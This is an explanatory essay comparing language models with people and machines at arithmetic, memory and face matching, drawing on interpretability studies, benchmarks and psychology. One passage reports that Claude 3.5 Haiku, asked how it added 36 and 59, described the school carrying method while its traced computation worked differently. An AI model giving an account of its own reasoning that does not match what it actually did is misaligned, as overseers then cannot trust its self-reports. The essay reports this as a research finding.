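Researchers can partly trace what a network does in a single pass. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Anthropic's researchers broke the network's signals down into features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable property of the text. To learn what each feature responded to, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

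They found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer. In that path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other dealt only with last digits, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

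The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model uses it for much more than plain sums. In one example, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature determines the last digit, because replacing a feature that merely happened to be active would not have had this effect.

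The researchers also asked the model how it had reached 95. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the trace of its calculation did not show that method. Anthropic's researchers say this is because the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, and separately learned to do sums as training adjusted its weights. A model's account of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates.

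### Clock faces and rules of thumb

Two other research groups describe learned addition differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a line that coils as the numbers increase. They propose that the models add using a "Clock" algorithm, which combines two numbers much like adding two turns of a clock hand.

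A simplified version with two dials shows how this could work for 36 + 59. The first dial has ten positions, 36 degrees apart, and represents the last digit. The 6 is at 216 degrees and the 9 is at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, or position 5. The second dial has a hundred positions, 3.6 degrees apart. On this dial, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4. They add up to 342 degrees, which is position 95.

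The hundred-position dial would be enough if the network's signals were perfectly precise. But an error of four degrees on that dial would change the answer by one, whereas the ten-position dial can tolerate errors of nearly 18 degrees. A network with imprecise signals is therefore more accurate if it takes the approximate size from the hundred-position dial and the last digit from the ten-position dial.

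In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe models doing arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. They mainly studied Meta's Llama models, on problems whose answers fit in one token. Individual neurons, the small units in a layer, each applied a rough rule, such as favouring answers in a certain range or with a certain pattern of digits. One neuron, for example, favoured 5, 05 and 005. No single rule is reliable, but several usually favour the right answer at once.

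These accounts conflict less than their names suggest. Anthropic's features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" could easily count as heuristics about range and pattern. If a network used a ten-position dial, a researcher who examined its neurons one at a time might also find one that favoured answers ending in 5. The accounts mainly disagree about whether the parts form a general method, like a clock that works for any pair of numbers within its range, or a collection of rules of thumb that may have gaps. The three groups studied different models with different techniques, so each could be right about the models it studied.

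None of the three describes a model that carries digits from column to column within one pass. This fits Hofstadter's guess that a thinking machine would do sums through its concepts of numbers.

Longer sums make carrying unavoidable. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B on 10,000 problems that each required adding three ten-digit numbers. They argue that the model estimates the carry into a column as a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

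$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The true carry is the whole-number part, 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and the carry makes 6, the first digit of the answer, 651.

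Wen and colleagues propose that the model's estimate of the carry potential $\Phi$ contains random noise, and that the model makes a mistake when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A true value of 1.51 would then lead to a wrong carry less than once in a million sums, but a true value of 0.98 would count as 1 about 42% of the time. The model's errors did cluster where the carry potential was close to a whole number, and they were typically off by one. The researchers could also correct many wrong answers by reading the column sum and the carry potential directly from the network's signals, so the model often had the right information but still wrote the wrong digit.

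Learned arithmetic does not have to be this unreliable, because a network's weights can hold an exact method for addition. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small network of the same general type as a language model to add, and verified its whole procedure, including the rare cases. Training on ordinary text does little to produce such a method, because long sums are a tiny part of what the model is trained to predict.

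### Why multiplication is harder

In addition, each column of the answer depends on one digit from each number and a carry. In multiplication, a column depends on many pairs of digits. Write $x_0, x_1, \dots$ for the digits of one number and $y_0, y_1, \dots$ for those of the other, starting from the right. Column $k$ of the answer, also counted from 0, then has this total:

$$t_k = x_0 y_k + x_1 y_{k-1} + \dots + x_k y_0 + \left\lfloor \frac{t_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

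The last term is the carry from the column to the right, which is that column's total divided by 10 and rounded down. The last digit of $t_k$ goes into the answer, and the rest moves left as the next carry. Any digit beyond the end of a number counts as 0. When both numbers have four digits, the thousands column adds up four products of digits and a carry that depends on six others, so the thousands digit of the answer depends on ten of the problem's sixteen products.

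In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, only to multiply four-digit numbers. The networks wrote their answers from right to left, which makes carrying easier. Even so, a two-layer network and a twelve-layer network trained on problems and answers each got fewer than 1% right. The two-layer network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and then the third from the right, but it never learned the four in between.

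The same two-layer design reached 100% when the researchers trained it differently. They first gave it examples with all the intermediate steps written out, then removed the steps a few at a time until only the problem and the answer remained. The network calculated products of pairs of digits, stored them at earlier positions in the text and retrieved them when needed. In another experiment, they trained the network to predict the running total for each column as well as the answer, and it reached 99% without any written steps, according to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?*.

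So two layers were enough to hold a working method, but training had difficulty finding it. Training adjusts a network in small steps, and a network that retrieves only some of the necessary products still gets the middle digits wrong, so training provides little guidance towards retrieving them all.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to the way the numbers are laid out. If one number runs along the top of a grid and the other down the side, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with just 321 weights can do it. By this argument, the distant connections that Bai and colleagues describe come from writing the numbers in a line, not from multiplication itself. That seems right, but it doesn't help a general language model much, because text comes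 in a line. A narrow system like this small network can use a layout that suits its one task, an advantage that a general system may lack.

The mistakes that models make in multiplication also suggest that they learn approximate size separately from exact digits. When Qwen3.5-2B gave a wrong product, it was off by only 1.1% on average. Bolton and colleagues also found that when the tens digit was wrong, it was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. A clock with two positions, odd and even, would produce this pattern. But the effect was weaker in a smaller Qwen model and absent in the Llama and Gemma models they tested, so it is weak evidence about language models in general. The noisy-carry account of addition did not transfer to multiplication, where it fitted the errors worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere.

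### How small errors add up

Long multiplication needs one digit product for every pair of digits, so two twenty-digit numbers need 400. If a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that all 400 are right is $0.999^{400}$, or about 67%. Doubling the length of the numbers quadruples the number of digit products, which makes small differences in reliability important:

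| Accuracy per digit product | Two 5-digit numbers | Two 10-digit numbers | Two 20-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 77.8% | 36.6% | 1.8% |
| 99.9% | 97.5% | 90.5% | 67.0% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 96.1% |

These figures leave out the additions. If a twenty-digit problem also needs 400 additions, each done with the same 99.9% accuracy, the chance of a correct answer falls from 67% to 45%.

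Tests on addition give some support to the assumption that errors are independent. Bie and colleagues looked at "close carries", which are columns that add up to exactly 9, just too little to carry, or exactly 10, just enough. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $n$ close carries in a sum right with probability $(1-p)^n$. A typical sum of two 75-digit numbers has 15 close carries, so a model with a 1% error rate on each would get 86% of such sums right, and a model with a 5% error rate would get 46% right. The pattern of errors in real models was close to this prediction, particularly for Gemma 3 27B, although several models did better than predicted on the last close carry.

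Independent errors cannot fully explain why models do worse on longer problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit ones. A three-digit problem has nine digit products, so if errors are independent, 59% corresponds to about 94.3% accuracy on each. At that rate, GPT-4 would get all sixteen digit products of a four-digit problem right about 39% of the time, nearly ten times the actual figure. On the longer problems, it must have either made more errors per step or failed to carry out the method at all.

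An experiment by Patil and colleagues points to one possible cause. They gave seven models sums of single-digit products, such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5, and told them to work step by step. All seven scored 100% with up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed between 20 and 30. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by hand involves adding 20 such products in the middle column. A model with 235 billion weights failed at the same point as one with 8 billion, so the researchers conclude that transformers have a hard limit on how many intermediate results they can hold at once.

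The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. A model that kept a running total would need to hold only one result at a time, so the collapse may have happened because these models used a poor procedure. The seven models tested also included GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are well behind the best models of 2026.

### Accuracy by number of digits

OpenAI's GPT-3 became much less accurate at addition as the numbers got longer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that, after seeing some solved examples, GPT-3 got essentially every two-digit addition right, but only about 80% of three-digit additions, 25% of four-digit additions and 9% of five-digit additions. It got only 29% of two-digit multiplications right.

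By late 2024, how well language models calculated depended heavily on whether they wrote out their reasoning. The computer scientist Yuntian Deng, interviewed for AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), said that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit multiplication. OpenAI's o1, which works through a long chain of thought before it answers, struggled beyond nine digits.

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test of calculation without written working. Sato gave GPT-5.2 no tools, told it to answer with only the integer, and had it multiply every pair of whole numbers from 1 upwards until it made a mistake. It got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right. Its first mistake was on 127 × 82, for which it gave 10,314 instead of 10,414.

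Testing every pair can reveal gaps that don't show in an average. Qwen2.5-72B got 98.6% of all products up to 99 × 99 right, yet its unbroken run of correct answers ended at 42. Smaller models in the same series had shorter runs, and the smallest answered 2 for 1 × 1. Sato also found that the small models did better on problems that were common in a large collection of web text, but this link almost disappeared for the largest model. This suggests that as models grow, they remember answers less and calculate them more. A single mistake ends a run, so its length can change a lot with the wording of the question. A 14-billion-weight model failed after 26 with one wording and after 43 with another.

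Ni's tests from August 2026 show how much a chain of thought can help. They cover 44 kinds of numerical tasks, such as arithmetic, comparing numbers and converting fractions, using whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers.

| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
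| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4% | 85.0% |

With more thinking, Gemini 3 lost hardly any accuracy as the numbers got longer. It used about 21 times as many tokens per problem, and it did slightly worse on the shorter numbers, where the extra steps mainly added opportunities for mistakes. Ni found that the gain on longer numbers was about three times as large for tasks that require a procedure, such as arithmetic, as for recognising or comparing values, as one would expect if a chain of thought mainly supplies extra steps. The comparison probably understates the benefit, because even at the minimal setting the model wrote an average of 169 tokens per answer, enough for some visible working.

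The same study shows that a model's skill at bare numerical tasks poorly predicts how well it uses numbers in context. GPT-5.4 had the lowest scores in the table but solved 96.8% of a set of school word problems, while Gemini 3 with minimal thinking solved 26.4%.

*LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal comparison, gives a more favourable picture of the newest models. It tests each model on seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, with five attempts at each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 attempts right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10.

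This is weak evidence about unaided calculation, since the page does not specify whether the models could use tools or how much they reasoned. The problems also have obvious digit patterns, and a model could have seen the answer to the last one in its training data. The page presents the perfect scores as a major improvement over May 2025, when no model solved the nine-digit problem, but the 2025 test would have marked the exact answer wrong. The expected answer was calculated in JavaScript, a programming language, which rounded the 18-digit product.

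Models from the previous year still make mistakes on very long additions. In tests by Bie and colleagues, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, and most of the models made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Misaligned numbers and close carries accounted for 88% of Claude's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini's. The researchers asked for only the answer and did not report the reasoning settings, so these results do not show how well the models would do with a long chain of thought.

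### Compared with people and calculators

These studies tested only models, so any comparison with people is rough. GPT-5.2 is almost certainly better than an average adult at multiplying small numbers without paper. It got 15,876 products right, and a person who made one mistake per thousand would get about 16 of those wrong. Few people could work out 126 × 117 in their heads that reliably, let alone in a second or two.

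A model that writes a chain of thought is better compared with a person who has pencil and paper. The careful person from the calculator example at the start took nearly seven minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers and had an 82% chance of getting the product right. A model with the same error rate per step would have the same chance. Gemini 3 used about 6,000 thinking tokens in Ni's tests, which would take about a minute at an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second. The model would finish well before the person with the pencil, but after someone who spent ten seconds typing the numbers into a calculator.

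Expert mental calculators set a much higher standard. In London in 1980, Shakuntala Devi multiplied two thirteen-digit numbers in her head, in 28 seconds according to Guinness World Records. The school method takes 169 single-digit multiplications for this, so a model using it would need about 99.994% accuracy on each to have a 99% chance of matching her answer. One success doesn't show how often Devi made mistakes. Published tests do not settle whether, without tools, the best models of 2026 can outdo the best human calculators.

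A calculator is faster than every model here and, within the number of digits it can hold, more reliable. Its lead grows as the numbers get longer, because a model's chance of a mistake rises with every step while the calculator's stays close to zero. A general system trained on text can therefore be superhuman at multiplying small numbers, compared with an average adult without paper, and still be far worse at arithmetic than the chip it runs on.

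People usually learn arithmetic long before advanced mathematics. Language models that still make mistakes in arithmetic without a calculator, however, now produce research mathematics, including solutions to some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

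## Is a language model's memory superhuman?

A language model runs on hardware that can store thousands of books for years without a wrong letter, but how its memory compares with a person's differs for each of its three stores. The weights hold information from training, the context window holds the text of the current session, and the software around the model may save notes between sessions. These correspond loosely to a person's long-term memory, working memory and diary.

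### How many bits fit in the weights?

A model that correctly states the value of $2^{100}$ may have seen it in training or worked it out, so the right answer alone doesn't show how much the model has stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training small models on random text. (This is not the Morris who co-wrote "Levels of AGI".) They picked each token at random from a list of 2,048, so the text had no patterns to learn, and a model could predict it better than chance only by storing it.

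They measured the amount stored in bits. Picking one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 bits, because $2^{11}$ is 2,048, so a random sequence of 64 tokens contains 704 bits. Someone who has the trained model can record the same sequence more briefly, because a token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes only $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. If the model gives each correct token a probability of one half, the sequence takes 64 bits, and the other 640 must be in the weights. For $N$ sequences of $S$ tokens, drawn from a list of $V$ tokens, the total amount stored is:

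$$M = N S \log_2 V - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x_i)}$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the $i$-th sequence. The researchers trained each model on larger and larger sets of sequences. The amount stored rose and then levelled off, and they took its highest value as the model's capacity. For models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters (weights), the capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

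At 3.6 bits each, a trillion parameters could hold 450 gigabytes of data. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the same parameters take up two terabytes on a disk. Storing data directly in that space would hold more than four times as much.

The figure for a trillion parameters is an extrapolation from models at least 50,000 times smaller, and the number of bits per parameter depends on the experiment. Morris and colleagues treat their estimate as a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to use the weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier studies that found 2 to 4 bits, with the lower figure from a test on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits for small transformers trained to memorise random labels. At these rates, a trillion parameters would hold about 100 to 500 gigabytes.

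### Comparing the weights with human memory

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that a normal adult's long-term memory contains about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. He based this on how quickly people take in and lose lasting information, and on how much information they need to perform as they do on memory tasks. A billion bits is less than one bit for each waking second of seventy years. The trillion-parameter model could hold 3,600 times as much, or nearly 800 times as much on the lowest estimate.

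But Landauer estimated how much people retain from experience, while Morris and colleagues measured the most that a network could be trained to store. The comparable figure for a person would be the most a brain could store, and using it reverses the result. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* cites estimates of between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between neurons, and similar figures for memory capacity. At one bit per synapse, the brain could hold between 3 and 280 times as much as the model. The 2.5 petabytes that Slate Star Codex quotes would be more than 5,000 times the model's capacity.

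These hardware figures aren't very reliable either, because the brain is highly redundant and a given synapse may not add to memory. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly because their brains have far more capacity than the facts require. If so, a model that filled every available bit might retrieve facts less flexibly.

A language model's weights store grammar, programming skill and rules of thumb for adding numbers, as well as knowledge of history. Memorizing random strings requires none of this, so a model that can also write an essay has fewer than 3.6 trillion bits available for facts.

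A better comparison would be how many facts a model and a person can each produce. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia, if its training repeated each fact 100 times. Most obscure facts appear far less often in ordinary training data. Still, a model that memorised even a few per cent of Wikidata could produce more names, dates and places than any person.

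### Knowing, quoting and being right

A large model's weights are superhuman in breadth of knowledge, at least compared with any one unaided person. Standard tests tend to understate this breadth. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 nine points out of ten for general knowledge, but its questions cover only what a well-educated adult could be expected to know. For example, top grades in American school examinations for advanced pupils are enough to meet its standard for history. A specialist's knowledge of one subject may still exceed the model's, particularly where little of that knowledge is in print.

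Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about one bit for every 520 training tokens, so it can have memorized at most a tiny part of the text word for word.

In their experiments with real web pages, they removed duplicates, cut the text into passages of 64 tokens, and asked models to complete each passage from its first 32. Models trained on very few passages could complete all of them. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it was almost the same as for passages the model had never seen. The remaining successes were therefore mostly good guesses at predictable text rather than recall.

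On the real web, famous texts appear many times, and a model can recite some of them. The experiment excludes such repetition by design. A large model can probably recite more well-known passages than most people, but it is unlikely to reproduce an ordinary article it saw once in training, and a person who read the article once couldn't either. A cheap memory card can reproduce it exactly, so training does not give a model the exact storage of its hardware, just as it does not give it the hardware's exact arithmetic.

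The weights also don't mark which of their contents are reliable. Language models sometimes hallucinate, stating invented facts as if they remembered them. One sample question in *A Definition of AGI* asks for the key strategy in Napoleon's victorious South African campaign. A good answer is that he never campaigned there. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations.

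A broad memory that sometimes invents things can be less useful than a narrow one that doesn't. Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and invents answers to the other 10, while a person answers 30 correctly and admits not knowing the rest. If each correct answer earns one point and each invented one loses $c$ points, the model scores $90 - 10c$ and the person scores 30. The person does better when $c$ is greater than 6. A penalty that large might be reasonable for medical advice but would be far too high for a pub quiz.

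### What does a million-token window hold?

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both from early 2026, have context windows of a million tokens, according to the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*. That is roughly 750,000 English words, which is longer than *War and Peace*.

Human working memory is tiny by comparison. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), a review by the psychologist Nelson Cowan, puts the limit at three to five chunks, fewer than the seven George Miller suggested in 1956. A chunk is anything a person already treats as a unit. The number 1066 is one chunk for someone who knows it as the date of the Battle of Hastings, but four for someone who sees only digits.

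A language model's context window is clearly superhuman in capacity and reading speed. The model has the whole text available the entire time, so the fairer comparison is with a person who has the book open on the desk, not one relying on memory. That person can check any sentence but needs days to read the book, while a model can read it in minutes. Dividing a million-token context window by the four chunks a person can hold in mind would give a ratio of 250,000, but this would mean very little, because a person halfway through a novel has already put much of the plot into long-term memory.

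A model may not use a sentence even if it is in the context window. In an earlier test, "Lost in the Middle", Liu and colleagues moved the relevant information within a long input. The models used it best when it was near the beginning or the end. Many later tests made the input longer, which makes the right passage harder to find but also adds passages that resemble it, so the results don't show which of the two causes the errors.

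### When old entries interfere with new ones

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) separated these causes by adapting a classic memory experiment. They gave models a stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque", followed later by "visual art: Pollock", and asked for the latest word in each category. The stream covered 46 categories in random order, with between 3 and 400 entries each, or up to 18,400 in total. The answer was always the last entry for the category, so there was no ambiguity about where to look. A nurse who needs a patient's latest blood pressure from a long chart has the same task.

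Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of entries per category, so each doubling of entries lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. As a hypothetical example, a model that dropped from 90% at 10 entries to 80% at 20 would be at 70% at 40 and 60% at 80. The mid-sized models started with perfect scores, but all except one were at 0% by 400 entries. The largest models declined more slowly and still did fairly well at 400.

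The wrong answers also changed as the number of entries grew. With few entries, a model that made a mistake usually gave a word from just before the latest one. With more entries, it gave words from further back, and eventually it often gave words that had never appeared in the stream.

To check that length was not the real cause, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and changed only the number of categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model, got nearly everything right with two categories but less than 5% right with all 46. In a different test, they kept 20 entries per category and lengthened each entry by joining words together. At ten words per entry, every model got less than 40% right.

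Across 30 models, those with more parameters resisted interference better ($p = 0.005$), but context window length made no detectable difference ($p = 0.886$). Together, these two factors explained only 26% of the variation between models, so other aspects of a model's design or training must also matter.

Telling the models to forget the earlier entries for a category improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and the errors then clustered on entries just before the instruction. It worked better to insert a fake question and answer, as if the first part of the task were over, and then continue the stream. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well on 150 entries per category as it normally did on 30 to 45.

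A chain of thought did not help in three of the four pairs of models that Wang and Sun compared. A model could in principle use its written steps to keep a table of the latest words, but rewriting a table of 46 words thousands of times would soon use up the space for its answer. Wang and Sun could test these models only up to about 100 entries per category because the models ran out of room.

Wang and Sun contrast this decline with earlier experiments on people, whose recall levels off as old entries build up. They conclude that models lack a human ability to discard outdated information. They may be right about the shape of the curve, but that doesn't mean people are better at this task. Someone who can hold four chunks in memory and has no paper might report 4 of the 46 categories correctly, or about 9%. A mid-sized model does much better than that with three entries per category, but worse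 with 400.

A person with pencil and paper could cross out each old word, write the new one beside it and get nearly everything right. At five seconds per entry, 18,400 entries would take more than 25 hours. A simple program with 46 labelled cells would make no mistakes and finish in a fraction of a second, because writing a new value into a cell erases the old one. A language model adds the new entry to its context window and leaves the old one there.

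Wang and Sun also suggest that the weakness is inherent in transformers. Their results support a milder claim, since larger models handled many more entries before failing. The experiments ended in May 2025, so they do not show how much the models of late 2026 have improved.

Software that manages a model's context window can make a large difference to its performance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, with the test organisers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an article from the research and consulting company Forrester, attributes the higher score to better memory. If so, how much of its window a system can use depends on the surrounding software as well as on the model.

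### What lasts after the session ends?

A language model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so a model that spends all day on a company's accounts will have no record of them the next morning unless software has saved one.

Developers have practical reasons for keeping the weights fixed. Changing them takes more training, which costs money and can damage old skills. The same weights usually serve many customers, so if the model learned from one customer's conversations, it could reveal that customer's secrets to another. Developers therefore tend to collect new data, train a new version and test it before release. *AGI Progress Journal* reports that xAI promised weekly improvements to Grok 4.2 instead of retraining that takes months, but notes that the company gave no hard measurements. Even a weekly update would not let the model remember what a user had taught it earlier the same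 day.

One possible solution is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers can train without changing the model's original weights. *A Definition of AGI* suggests that a continually updated adapter could serve as a long-term memory. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter for adapters on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. At that rate, an adapter with ten million parameters could hold about 2.5 megabytes.

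Learning new information may be a bigger problem for a language model than having room to store it. In the same study, an adapter on a smaller Qwen model was trained for up to 16,000 steps on the largest set of random sequences. It learned what random text generally looks like, but did not memorise any sequence well enough to count. People remember a name or a route after one or two exposures, although they too would struggle with random strings.

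Most products with a memory use a simpler method. The software saves some text, such as a user's address or a summary of an earlier conversation, and later puts it back in the context window. Saved text does not fade, so it preserves a shopping list much better than a person's memory does. But the system has to decide what to save and find the right note later, as with any outside database. If one note gives a user's old address and another gives the new one, they may also cause the kind of interference that Wang and Sun measured.

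*Continual Learning*, a blog essay, argues that reading and writing an external store is not enough for learning from experience, which would also require the system to refine its internal representations and apply what it has learned to new tasks. An accountant who has done a hundred tax returns remembers some clients, but has become quicker and better at noticing when something looks wrong. A model with notes on a hundred returns can look up every client, but may be no better at doing the next return.

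But notes can contain methods as well as facts. According to Forrester, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own libraries of Python code while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, though this learning "dies with the run". There is no technical reason why software could not save the code for another session. A system could keep a skill this way if a person or the model itself could write it down. Recognising a painter's style or sensing that a customer is annoyed is hard to put into instructions, and improving at such things probably does require changing the weights.

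A system with saved notes has a superhuman record of whatever it wrote down, compared with people who have no notes. Most people have a diary or a phone, which largely removes this advantage. Deployed models remain much worse than an ordinary adult at improving through daily practice.

### The memory scores in "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* reaches a similar view of lasting memory by giving models the kinds of tests psychologists give people. Its method comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of mental abilities based on a century of statistical work on human test scores. The paper scores models on ten abilities, each worth ten points, and three of them concern memory.

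| Ability | Sample tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | reverse a short list; answer questions about a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term storage | recall yesterday's conversation or a shopping list | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term retrieval | list uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |

GPT-5 scored 8 of the 30 points for memory and 49 of the 70 points for everything else. Its total was 30 points higher than GPT-4's, and only two of those points came from memory.

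The low score for working memory comes mainly from the sound and image tests. Both models got full marks on the text tests, but these are easy, such as appending 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and then reversing it. A model can pass them and still fail to keep track of 46 changing categories.

The zeros for storage depend partly on what counts as part of the system. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues call long context windows and document search "capability contortions" that compensate for a missing memory. They argue that long windows are expensive to run and cannot hold weeks of accumulated work, and that search can find documents but does not replace a memory that develops with experience. They say a system that must relearn its circumstances every session has "amnesia". Someone who counts Otto's notebook as part of his memory would probably give a model with saved notes more than zero.

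Critics have mostly accepted the individual scores and questioned how to combine them. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to plain averages because they let strengths hide weaknesses. GPT-5's working memory has a plain average of 43.8 out of 100 across text, sound, images and combinations of these. Its geometric mean, which a single very low score can pull close to zero, is 1.9. The plain average is more informative for someone who needs only text, while the geometric mean is more informative for a job that requires every part.

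*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) argues for unequal weights and notes that CHC theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues score the two separately, which gives them 20% of the total. *From Checklists to Clusters* offers illustrative weights that give them 14% and put more on reasoning and general knowledge. Applying those weights to the published scores would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%. *A Definition of AGI* accepts that other weights would be reasonable. It also warns that a system could score 90% in total with zero for storage, and therefore recommends reporting the score for each ability.

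*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more basic problem that psychologists validated these tests on people, so the same questions may not measure the same ability in a machine. Test conditions may not be comparable either, because a tester can change a model's memory, tools and instructions. *A Definition of AGI*, for example, turns tools off for its tests of arithmetic and text memory but allows web search for questions about current affairs, because the model's weights contain nothing from after training.

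In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone scoring a newer system would first have to decide whether its saved notes count as memory. If they do, the system can easily recall yesterday's shopping list and would no longer score zero for storage. Otherwise, a model with fixed weights will score close to zero for storage, however much it has improved in other ways.

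## Do general models match specialised systems at faces and chess?

Computer hardware does exact arithmetic and storage by design, but engineers had to build or train separate systems to match faces and play chess. These two abilities therefore test whether a general model acquires, in its weights, what narrow systems already do well. Both also have established tests that can be used on narrow systems and general models.

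### How a face matcher works

A face matcher finds the face in each of two photographs and aligns it. A neural network then converts each face into a vector, a list of numbers also called a template. Developers train the network to give similar vectors for photographs of the same person, even in different lighting, and dissimilar vectors for different people. The matcher measures the distance between the two vectors and reports a match if that distance is below a threshold.

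Real templates are much longer, but three numbers are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a passport photograph gives the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a live photograph of the traveller gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). The distance between them is

$$\sqrt{(0.6-0.8)^2 + (0.8-0.6)^2 + (0-0)^2} \approx 0.28$$

A stranger's photograph gives the vector (0, 0.6, 0.8), which is 1.02 away from the passport photograph's vector. With a threshold of 0.5, the matcher accepts the traveller and rejects the stranger.

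A face matcher's false-match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts, and its false-non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly rejects. Loosening the threshold for a match raises the first rate and lowers the second. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) describes the threshold as a policy choice for the system's owner. Apple, for example, claims a false-match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, which unlocks its phones.

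Checking a claimed identity takes one comparison, such as a traveller's face against a passport. Searching a gallery means comparing one photograph with everyone in a database to find out who it shows. Some search systems return only the faces that pass a threshold, while others return a fixed number of the closest faces for a person to review, however poor the matches. If the person in the photograph isn't in the gallery, every face on the fixed-length list is wrong. Police arrested two innocent men, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, after face searches.

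### Matchers against trained people

Phillips, Yates and colleagues compared four algorithms with five groups of people in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018). Three of the groups were experts at recognising faces. According to *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (University of New South Wales, 2018), forensic examiners write reports for courts, reviewers make quicker decisions on matters such as visa applications, and super-recognisers have a natural gift for faces. The other two groups were fingerprint examiners and students.

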